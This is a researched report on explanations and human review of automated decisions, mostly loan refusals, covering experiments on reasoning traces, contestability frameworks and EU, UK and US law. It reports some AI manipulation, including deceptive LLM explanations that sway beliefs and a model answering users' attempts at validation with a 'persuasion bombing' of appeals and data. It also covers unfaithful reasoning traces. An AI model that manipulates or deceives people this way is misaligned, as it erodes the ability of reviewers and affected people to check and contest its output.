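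### Why written reasoning persuades

People tend to treat fluent reasoning as a sign of competence. This is often sensible with human colleagues, because someone who doesn't understand a problem will usually struggle to analyze it coherently. But a language model can produce equally coherent text for a right answer and a wrong one. In the MIT Solve experiment, Lane and colleagues found that evaluators were more likely to follow the AI when its rationale was persuasive and consistent across criteria.

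The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues suggests how misleading this cue can be. Participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the raw trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. We calculate from the published figures that about 55% of the answers with helpful traces were right, compared with 44% of those with unhelpful ones. Acceptance therefore differed by 51 percentage points, but correctness by only about 11. Participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some of the gap in acceptance may have arisen because people who had decided an answer was wrong marked its trace down.

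Participants also rated the raw traces helpful in only 56.5% of responses, compared with 83.0% for the arguments written afterwards, although the model had produced the traces while working towards its answers and a different model had written the arguments. Palod and colleagues suggest that developers train models to write satisfying responses, and that such responses leave people feeling they have understood.

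If fluency is what persuades people, a longer explanation will not necessarily persuade them more. Chen and colleagues found no difference in agreement between one-paragraph and three-paragraph explanations, contrary to older research on persuasion. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

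People may also read a model's reasons instead of checking the case themselves. Rollwagen and colleagues interpret the nurse planners' eye movements this way, although three of their 16 participants missed the reasons. The latest account of the MIT Solve experiment attributes the loss of productive overrides to evaluators reading persuasive text instead of verifying the proposal themselves. An officer who has read three paragraphs about an applicant's debts may feel they have reviewed the file properly, even though they have read only the model's description of it.

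This can't be the whole explanation, because some people are persuaded even after working out their own answer. Participants in the hiring experiment had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's decision, and in the second phase they had the better information when they did so. The AI's reasoning still made them more likely to agree with it in the end. In one of the visual puzzle experiments by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% and left their confidence about the same. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, although their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. Explanations can evidently make people more confident in a decision without giving them better grounds for it.

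Workload probably makes both problems worse. Lane and colleagues link their findings to the mental effort of screening many proposals quickly. Suppose each of the loan officer's 200 refusals came with a 200-word explanation. Reading them all at 240 words a minute would take nearly three hours, not counting the time to check payslips. An officer under that pressure would be tempted to read the explanation and check nothing else. But written reasoning can persuade people even when their workload is light. The hiring experiment set no deadline for decisions, and its software made participants wait five seconds before they could choose.

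### Questioning the model

An officer who doubts a written reason can question the model about it, which is impossible with a score or a heat map, but the reply comes from the same model. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes a study of management consultants who used a language model to recommend business strategies. When they tried to validate its output, it responded with appeals to logic, trust and emotion, and sometimes with large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't requested. Randazzo, one of the researchers, calls this "persuasion bombing" and told MIT Sloan that people may accept the output because it has worn them down.

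The small first study by Kim and colleagues also found little benefit from further questioning. Participants answered three questions with ChatGPT's help, then tried again using follow-up prompts, such as asking it why its answer might be wrong. They corrected a wrong answer in only three of 47 cases and kept the same answer in the rest. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

Evidence from outside the conversation seemed to help more. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. One participant asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its calculation until they checked a source and found the mistake.

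## Can the person affected use an explanation to contest the decision?

The loan applicant is in a weaker position than the loan officer, who can open the file, run the model again and approve the loan despite the model's result. The applicant has a refusal letter and can change the outcome only by persuading the lender.

The counterfactual about earning 5,000 more helps with recourse but not with contesting. In recourse, as Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, the applicant earns more, so their true chance of repaying rises and the decision changes too. Contesting changes only the decision, because the applicant claims they would have repaid all along.

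Huang and Grote add that recourse usually depends on facts the applicant can change, such as income, while a discrimination challenge depends on facts the applicant can't easily change, such as race, sex or age. A single counterfactual is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes.

### Three decisions about one applicant

Freiesleben and colleagues formalize the two senses in which a refusal can be wrong by comparing the lender's actual decision with two others. In the table, 1 means approval and 0 means refusal.

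| Decision | Formula | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | d* = y | Approve if this applicant would in fact repay (y = 1). |
| Epistemically correct | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 | Approve if more than half of the people with this applicant's true facts, x, would repay. |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 | Refuse, because the model's estimate from the facts on file, x̃, is only 0.40. |

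Both standards of correctness come from the lender, which wants to lend to people who will repay and has chosen a threshold, τ, of 0.50. Freiesleben and colleagues chose these standards because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender should find it hard to reject an argument based on its own principles. However, the framework doesn't cover applicants who object that the threshold is too strict or that the data reflect past discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also contest decisions on such ethical grounds.

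They then distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid. |
| Epistemic contestability | The lender refused someone whose true facts put them above the threshold. |
| Somewhere contestability | The model gives the wrong decision for some set of facts close to the applicant's. |
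| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model gives the wrong estimate for some set of facts close to the applicant's. |

If the file is accurate and the refusal is epistemically incorrect, both of the "somewhere" errors must also be present, but either error can be present without the refusal being incorrect. Only the top two levels concern the applicant's own case, so only they give the lender sufficient reason to reverse the decision.

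### Why a strange explanation is not enough

Selbst and Barocas suggested that people can find mistakes by comparing an explanation with their intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues ask how much this comparison can prove, assuming the intuition is right.

A model trained on a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers rejected one applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Two applications this similar should presumably get the same decision, so the model seems to have made a mistake, but the mistake could be either the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382.

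In a version of one of their counterexamples, the applicant can be right about the model and still lose. Suppose each applicant is described by a single number, x, which equals their true chance of repayment. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.50. An applicant with x = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while a very similar applicant with x = 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. As intuition suggests, the two deserve the same decision, but the lender should have refused both, because their true chances are 0.20 and 0.26.

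A LIME explanation proves even less about whether a decision was wrong. For the German applicant, LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight, so asking for more money raised the estimated chance of repayment. If LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, and a larger loan should lower the chance of repayment, some of the model's estimates near this applicant must be wrong. But an estimate can be wrong without changing the decision. An applicant whose true chance of repayment is 0.60 should get the loan whether the model estimates 0.60 or 0.80.

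The third method, Anchors, finds a short rule that almost always determines the decision for similar applicants. In the German data, one rule that led to refusal combined the state of the applicant's checking account with a loan term of more than 31.5 months. An applicant might reply that people with good savings should get loans of that length. If the applicant is right, and enough similar applicants meet both conditions, the model is making wrong decisions about some of them, but not necessarily about this one.

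These results show that a conflict with intuition can't prove a refusal wrong, but it can still be a reason to investigate. The German applicant could fairly ask the lender which of the two decisions it stands by. Freiesleben and colleagues consider such a conflict a very weak signal because most models make errors somewhere. Their example probably exaggerates how often these conflicts occur, since they deliberately let the model overfit its data. The model was 68% accurate, but 70% of the borrowers were good risks, so approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate.

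### Evidence that should reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: disagreement among equally good models, incorrect data, and relevant facts left out of the model.

Models can disagree because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set a model's starting point. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same process, all about equally accurate, and 65 refuse the applicant while 35 approve. If refusal is epistemically correct, 35 of the models are wrong about this applicant, and if approval is correct, 65 are. Either way, a model drawn at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong. This disagreement is called *predictive multiplicity*, and the lower bound is the smaller of the two shares:

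θ̂ = min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

The argument assumes that the file is accurate and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used. Even then, 35% is a bound on the chance that the lender's way of choosing a model produces a wrong decision about this applicant, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. The lender could also average the 100 estimates, get 0.46, and refuse again. Disagreement among the models therefore seems a better reason to have a person reconsider the case than to approve it automatically. Agreement wouldn't prove the refusal right, because all the models learned from the same data.

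An applicant has a stronger case when the data are wrong. The file might include a debt that the applicant has paid off, or a court judgment against someone else with the same name. If the applicant proves the error and the corrected file scores 0.54, the lender should approve the loan, because to refuse it would have to doubt the model it relied on before. If the corrected file scores 0.47, the refusal stands despite the error. The applicant therefore needs to see the file and also needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access, which means being able to find out what the model would return with the right facts.

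In the third case, the file is accurate but incomplete. For example, it may omit the applicant's new permanent contract. If the contract tripled the odds of repayment, it would raise the chance of repayment from 0.40 to 0.67. The refusal was epistemically correct given the facts on file, but it is incorrect once the lender counts the contract. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1947 and which requires people to base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They prove that a lender who makes the best possible use of an extra fact will, on average, make no more normatively incorrect decisions than one who makes the best possible use of the original facts alone.

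This proof covers a lender that knows the extra fact about everyone. Applicants who contest a refusal will mostly send in facts that help them, so a lender that accepts all such evidence at face value could approve too many people. The model also has no field for the contract, so the applicant has to argue for how much it should count. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation, and it carries the risk that Dawes and colleagues described, of people finding too many exceptions. (Some mistakes are beyond any evidence. An applicant with poor prospects might win the lottery and repay the loan, but can't show this in advance.)

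Lenders could object that providing this evidence is expensive, because they would have to train extra models, read what applicants send in, and answer queries that might expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest could be meaningless without the evidence, and that a lender unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. They also argue that European data protection law may already entitle people to it.

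### Which mistakes can a counterfactual reveal?

Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to trigger a review, so a conflict with intuition might be sufficient. They consider three kinds of mistake and conclude that counterfactuals often don't provide even that much evidence.

One ground for contesting a decision is discrimination. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. He needed a counterfactual explanation that he would have been offered an interview if he had scored better on the test. He would also have had to show that his illness caused the low score and had little bearing on the work. By contrast, a statement like "if you were white, you would have been offered an interview" might be enough by itself.

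An employer might give an applicant only a counterfactual about work experience. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, cited by Huang and Grote, call choosing explanations in one's own interest "explanation hacking". Even an honest employer would have a lot to check, because changing both an applicant's race and sex might reverse the decision even if changing either alone would not. Two yes-or-no characteristics give three combinations of changes to test, and ten give 1,023.

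A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have if he weren't vegan. The pattern is reasonable, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, which tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual gives him something to dispute if he knows enough about iron, anemia and his own condition to see its relevance. A loan applicant might be in a similar position if their eight months in the job began when another company took over their employer.

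Counterfactuals are least efficient at revealing errors in the data. In another example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. If the bank tells her she would have qualified with a ratio below a certain figure, she can work out that hers is already lower. If the counterfactual is about something else, she may never find the error. It would be simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

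### Letting applicants query the model

Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals. A loan applicant with five queries might use one to correct a salary, another to change their sex, and a third to remove an old debt. The applicant, rather than the lender, chooses what to test. This resembles the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, but an applicant could use it to look for discrimination as well as to correct the file.

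The number of queries has to be limited, because someone who asked enough of them might reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Applicants therefore have to choose their queries well. Huang and Grote compare this to seeing a doctor about a headache. Patients know their own lives best but may not know which details matter. Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who understand the model and have seen earlier disputes.

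*Humans in the Contestability Loop* offers some evidence that explanations can help people contest decisions. The researchers worked with social counselors to design an interface for understanding and contesting a welfare fraud detection system's output. Explanations helped counselors find grounds for a challenge and communicate with clients, and conversational explanations let them ask questions more flexibly, but human intervention remained crucial.

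Case workers cost money, though, and people who learn how a model works may be able to manipulate it. Huang and Grote note that privileged people are better able to do this, which could worsen inequality. They leave open how much cost is acceptable.

### Does a reasoning trace do better?

A reasoning trace can reveal some errors that a counterfactual would miss. If the trace lists the current job as starting eight months ago, an applicant who has been there for three years will notice the error, which a counterfactual about income would not reveal. A feature attribution that lists the same start date would work just as well, and a copy of the applicant's file would work better, because a trace may include only some of the entries.

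A trace can also contain an error that isn't in the applicant's file. If the model misread a salary that was correct in the file, the applicant would have to see both the file and the trace to show the mistake.

Like the officer, the applicant would then have to find out whether the error mattered. A single changed answer after the correction would not be good evidence that it did, because a language model's answers can vary from one run to the next. Suppose the lender runs the original and corrected applications 20 times each, and the model approves the original twice and the corrected one 15 times. That would be good evidence that the error mattered.

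A trace's main advantage is that it may include an inference as well as a fact. If it includes the inference that a short time in the job suggests an unstable income, the applicant can explain about the takeover. But if the trace is unfaithful, refuting the inference may not change the decision. The lender may also not disclose the trace. The mortgage system built by Cheng and colleagues, for example, writes applicants a separate message.

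### Systems that recompute the decision

Some researchers want the stated reasons to be part of the decision procedure, so that successfully challenging one can change the outcome. In one method, described in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026), each argument starts with a strength. The system adds the strength of arguments that support it and subtracts the strength of arguments that attack it. It accepts an application only if the case for acceptance ends up stronger than the case for rejection.

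In the following example, the applicant attacks the argument about job tenure with a permanent contract, which has a strength of 0.20. All strengths in the example are invented.

| Argument | Before the challenge | After the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Debts take up much of the income (supports refusal) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Only eight months in the job (supports refusal) | 0.20 | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 |
| No missed payments (supports approval) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
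| **Total for refusal** | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| **Total for approval** | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Decision** | Refuse | Approve |

This applicant can be sure that the argument affected the decision, unlike someone who refutes a sentence in a trace. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a similar design in which each argument also links to the text that supports it. Users could add a premise or change an argument's strength, and the system would recalculate the rest.

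*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes contesting a decision as a dialogue. Suppose a lender refuses someone a youth loan because they are over 18. The applicant replies that unemployed people under 25 also qualify. The lender then points to an identity card that gives the applicant's age as 26. The applicant can dispute this only by showing that the card is wrong or that the system misread it. The appeal ends when one side cannot give a strong enough reply. Applicants could also argue that the lender applied the wrong rule, or that it approved someone in the same circumstances.

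Dignum and colleagues treat the AI system as a black box, so their dialogue tests whether the lender can justify the decision under its own rules, not whether the stated reasons reflect how the system reached it. An applicant can therefore win without learning why the system rejected the application.

Someone has to specify the rules. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, Henin and Le Métayer's *Algocate* (2021), an interactive tool that generates evidence for and against a decision, requires a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength, which is difficult to achieve in practice. Twenty arguments can conflict in up to 190 pairs, and someone has to resolve each conflict. In the loan example, the refusal would have stood if the lender had given the permanent contract a strength of 0.05 instead of 0.20. An applicant may therefore win the argument about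 the facts and still be refused because of a number the lender chose. Dignum and colleagues accept that automated arbitration would need a strict list of permitted arguments, and suggest that people should be able to contest that list too.

Language models may reduce this burden. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) introduces ArgEval, which automatically maps the options in a type of decision and builds general arguments for and against each one. Because the arguments are general, people can correct the reasoning behind many cases at once. ArgEval performed competitively at recommending treatments for glioblastoma, a brain cancer, and contesting its arguments could improve its performance further, according to the paper. The paper didn't test ArgEval with users, so it isn't yet clear whether patients or doctors could make such challenges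 themselves. A lender would also have to check that the rules a language model wrote matched the lender's actual rules.

### Fewer appeals after an explanation

Explanations may also make people less inclined to challenge a decision. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants rated their intention to appeal on a seven-point scale.

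| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached its recommendation | 4.33 |

Explanations also raised participants' confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Feeling that the court respected them accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, more than any other factor.

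A court could see this as a success, because appeals take time and money, and someone with no grounds for one is better off knowing it. But the averages don't show whether the people who lost interest in appealing had good grounds. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavorable rulings, 100 of them mistaken, and explanations reduce appeals from 600 to 450. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Situation | Mistaken rulings appealed, of 100 | Correct rulings appealed, of 900 |
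|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 540 |
| Explanation discourages everyone equally | 45 | 405 |
| Explanation helps people judge their case | 70 | 380 |

In the second row, 15 people lose the chance to correct a mistaken ruling. In the third row, 10 more people challenge a mistaken ruling than in the second, although the total number of appeals is the same.

Two of the findings suggest that explanations may deter some warranted challenges. A general explanation of how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of how it reached its recommendation, though a general explanation can't reveal an error in a particular case. Feeling respected is also not evidence that a ruling is correct. However, learning that a process is reliable can be a legitimate reason to expect fewer errors. Participants were also only imagining a ruling, and people facing a real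 one would have more at stake and might read the explanation more critically.

Respect may also matter for its own sake. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) examine the right to an explanation in court using utilitarian, rights-based and relational theories. A utilitarian might value explanations mainly for effects such as fewer mistakes, while someone concerned with people's dignity could value them even if they corrected no mistakes. But an explanation that makes people feel respected while discouraging well-founded appeals would be hard to defend on either view.

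Many people with good grounds don't appeal anyway. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes a study of people applying for public services in the United States and India. Applicants needed to know the reason for a denial to contest it, but that wasn't enough, because some were afraid to object or had no access to legal knowledge. If explanations also make such people more trusting, even fewer of them may appeal.

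### Who should judge the dispute?

A challenge also needs someone to decide it. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) divides an ideal dispute into six steps. A person discovers a harmful decision, asks for an explanation, considers whether to object, and presents an argument. The system may offer a justification, and then someone settles the dispute.

In Diakopoulos's loan example, the explanation for a refusal is that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is above the bank's limit. The justification is that the limit is part of a responsible lending policy, which protects people from debts they can't afford. An applicant could dispute the facts by showing that the ratio is wrong, or dispute the policy by arguing that a fair lending norm should override it. Diakopoulos argues that AI systems can't and shouldn't settle either kind of dispute.

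The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports that research on AI judges by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis found that language models could be talked into a verdict, "sometimes to a striking degree". *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on legal questions that experts would be likely to disagree about, points out that a judge should be open to good arguments but not so impressionable that any argument works. If a lender let such a model decide appeals, applicants who could write persuasively, or pay someone who could, might have an unfair advantage.

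Diakopoulos cites Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025), who argue that operators can contest a system's output only if they can see the reasons meant to justify it and have the authority to act on them. An operator who reviews someone else's challenge needs both too. A loan officer who signed the refusal may also be reluctant to admit a mistake, so a different reviewer would be better. But a new reviewer who reads the model's case for refusal could be persuaded by it, as evaluators were in the MIT Solve experiment.

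Applicants also can't assume that the lender will cooperate. Diakopoulos describes research by Pi and colleagues (2026) on dozens of real disputes, in which organizations sometimes denied responsibility, withheld information, or delayed. A single applicant can do little about this, but Diakopoulos suggests that unions and public-interest groups can often gather more evidence and keep up the pressure for longer. A group could also compare many refusals and find a pattern of discrimination that no applicant could detect from one letter.

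## What explanations and human review does the law require?

The European Union's main rules on explanations and human review are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Newer laws deal with credit, employment and high-risk AI. The table shows when each rule applies, what the decision subject can obtain, and whether a person must review the decision.

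| Rule | When it applies | What the decision subject can obtain | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | A clear explanation of the assessment | Human intervention and a review of the decision |
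| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| US: Regulation B | Credit refusals, automated or not | The specific principal reasons | None |
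| California: SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on an automated system | Notice afterwards and, on request, a description of the data used | A reviewer must corroborate the output first |

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a general ban, which applies even if nobody objects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

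The SCHUFA case limited lenders' ability to avoid these rules by having an employee make the final decision. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerned a woman, OQ, who could not get a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

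The CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be the decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the result. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't owe applicants an explanation, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

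The Court did not say what percentage of refusals would show that a bank draws strongly on a score. In the earlier example of 1,000 refusals, an officer who saw only a score overturned 48 and so followed the model about 95% of the time, which looks like "almost all cases". A court would also need to know what the officer did before agreeing with the model, because an officer who investigated every application could end up with the same figure if the model was usually right.

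### What the explanation has to contain

Article 15 entitles people subject to these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal scholars disagreed for years about what this meant. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) describes the narrow reading by Wachter and others, under which an organization has to explain only how its system works in general, not why it reached a particular decision.

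The Court of Justice rejected that reading in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain sociodemographic data "equal weighting". According to the judgment on BAILII, a legal database, it also sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

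The Vienna court handling the dispute therefore asked whether CK should get enough information to check that the explanation was true. Its expert thought she needed the data about her, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could verify this information.

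According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling requires the company to explain the method it "actually applied" clearly enough for the person to see which of their data were used and how. The explanation must also enable them to challenge the decision. Radtke notes in *Right to explanation* that disclosing the algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Court suggested telling people to what extent different data would have changed the result, but this kind of counterfactual explanation may leave out the entry that is wrong.

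A lender that relied on a reasoning trace could have trouble meeting this standard. The words "actually applied" suggest that the explanation must describe how the system really reached its result, so an unfaithful trace would arguably fall short even if it were plausible and every fact in it were correct. The explanation must also be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", according to the passage of the ruling quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. A raw trace of thousands of words meets none of these requirements, but if the lender shortens it, the summary may no longer match the process.

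The Court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets, as Austria's did. Under this procedure, a regulator with access to the system could also test whether the explanation is true, which someone in CK's position can hardly do.

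### When is human involvement meaningful?

European regulators' guidelines, as Metikoš summarizes them, require a human reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, not just a symbolic role. Courts have applied this test in litigation over Uber's dismissal of drivers.

Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software looked for suspicious behavior, and two employees on a risk team had to agree to each deactivation. An Amsterdam court initially accepted this as human intervention, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021* (2021). In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in three of the four cases. It considered the reviews not much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to a note published by Fountain Court (2023) and written by a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer.

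The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber's rules required employees on the risk team to consider other facts besides the software's findings to confirm or rule out fraud. But Uber didn't explain how the employees had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. In the fourth case, Uber had interviewed the driver before deactivating the account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

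It makes sense to look for an interview, because a driver accused of needless detours may know about a closed road that is missing from the software's data. An employee who has only that data has little basis for disagreeing with the software. But an interview shows only that the employee had a chance to learn something new, since the employee could have listened and still followed the software.

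The court ordered Uber to tell the three drivers which factors had counted and how much weight each had carried overall. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the drivers' union ADCU, Uber responded with more information about the human review, which the court had already dismissed as symbolic. In October 2023, a judge found that Uber had not complied for two of the drivers and owed them 584,000 euros in penalties.

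The French data protection authority reports in CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) that its Dutch counterpart imposed a much larger fine on Uber in August 2026, of 824,990,000 euros, for other deactivations in which it found no human involvement. These were temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

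The Court of Appeal held that Article 15 requires this kind of explanation only for solely automated decisions, so it rejected the request from the driver who had been given an interview. Metikoš criticizes this restriction because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Metikoš also points out that Austria's data protection authority had granted a similar request in 2020 for a decision that was not fully automated.

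As the Amsterdam court reads the law, a lender that automates its refusals must explain them, but one that employs a genuine reviewer can explain less. Treating review as a substitute for explanation in this way would be reasonable if reviewers reliably caught mistakes, but in most of the experiments described earlier they missed many. Organizations may also add a reviewer just to escape the rules. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) quotes a 2019 warning by the researcher Ben Wagner about "quasi-automation", in which people act as rubber stamps in an otherwise automated process.

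### Rules that apply even when a person decides

For consumer credit, a newer EU law closes much of this gap. Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 20, 2026, gives applicants a right to an explanation whenever automated processing was "involved" in assessing them. They keep that right even if a loan officer carefully reviewed the file and signed the decision.

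According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also express a view, request human intervention, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. Reviewing the decision matters in the loan case because a lender that reconsidered only the 0.40 might confirm it without asking whether the officer should have counted the new permanent contract.

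The EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which people take part. Article 86 applies when an organization makes a decision "on the basis of" output from certain high-risk systems, including many that assess creditworthiness or job applicants, and the decision significantly harms someone's interests. That person has the right to ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so Radtke expects its scope to be limited. A refused applicant would still have good reason to ask about the system's role, because an honest answer would include whether the officer had any grounds for refusal besides the model's recommendation.

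Article 14 of the Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse their output. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these duties come close to requiring the "approve anyway" button and someone able to use it, but they don't give the applicant a right to see the reasons for a decision.

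Lenders do not have to meet these duties yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to credit and hiring systems, and Article 14 is among the postponed duties. It is less clear whether Article 86 is postponed, because it applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk but belongs to a separate chapter on enforcement and remedies. Until that is settled, an applicant would do better to rely on the Consumer Credit Directive or the GDPR.

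### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in 2026. Under the new articles, an organization may generally make significant decisions by automated means if it provides safeguards, whereas the EU bans such decisions by default. Stricter limits remain in the UK for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

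The UK safeguards resemble the EU's. The organization must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22C does not specify how detailed the information must be, so a UK applicant who wants reasons may still need to use the right of access in Article 15.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". When assessing whether involvement was meaningful, the organization must consider the extent to which it reached the decision through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. A refusal that rests almost entirely on a score of 0.40 would therefore be hard to present as the loan officer's own decision. Ministers can also make regulations specifying when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. These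 could give organizations more certainty than the courts have provided, but the power would also let a government loosen the test.

### The United States

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies whether a person or a machine made the credit decision. A lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, however accurate that score is.

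In practice, lenders choose from standard reasons, usually giving no more than four. A typical reason is that the balances on the applicant's credit cards are too high compared with their limits. An applicant who has just paid off the cards would know what to dispute. The reason "length of employment" would be less useful to someone whose file contains the wrong start date, because it names the factor but not the value on file. Regulation B also does not entitle the applicant to have a person reconsider the refusal.

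Colorado is still working out how specific reasons should be. In October 2026, its Department of Law issued draft rules under a new state law on automated decisions. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on the draft, argues that telling a rejected job applicant that the employer considered "employment information" does not help much. An applicant told that the file showed four months of relevant experience and the employer wanted twelve could dispute the four months, or argue that the employer had misapplied the requirement. Thornhill also wants reviewers to have authority to change the decision, and organizations to record at the time what those reviewers considered. The department has not adopted these proposals.

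Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 on September 30, 2026. From July 1, 2027, it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must first corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, the person's work, or witness interviews. According to SmarterArticles, the employer may not use output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or judges inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

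This is a more concrete test than "meaningful" involvement, and it rightly requires a reviewer who finds nothing to support the output to reject it. But a reviewer can corroborate an output without testing it. A supervisor reviewing a low productivity score could find a past complaint about the worker without checking whether the scanner was broken that week. If the personnel records contain earlier warnings from the same system, the supervisor may also mistake them for independent evidence.

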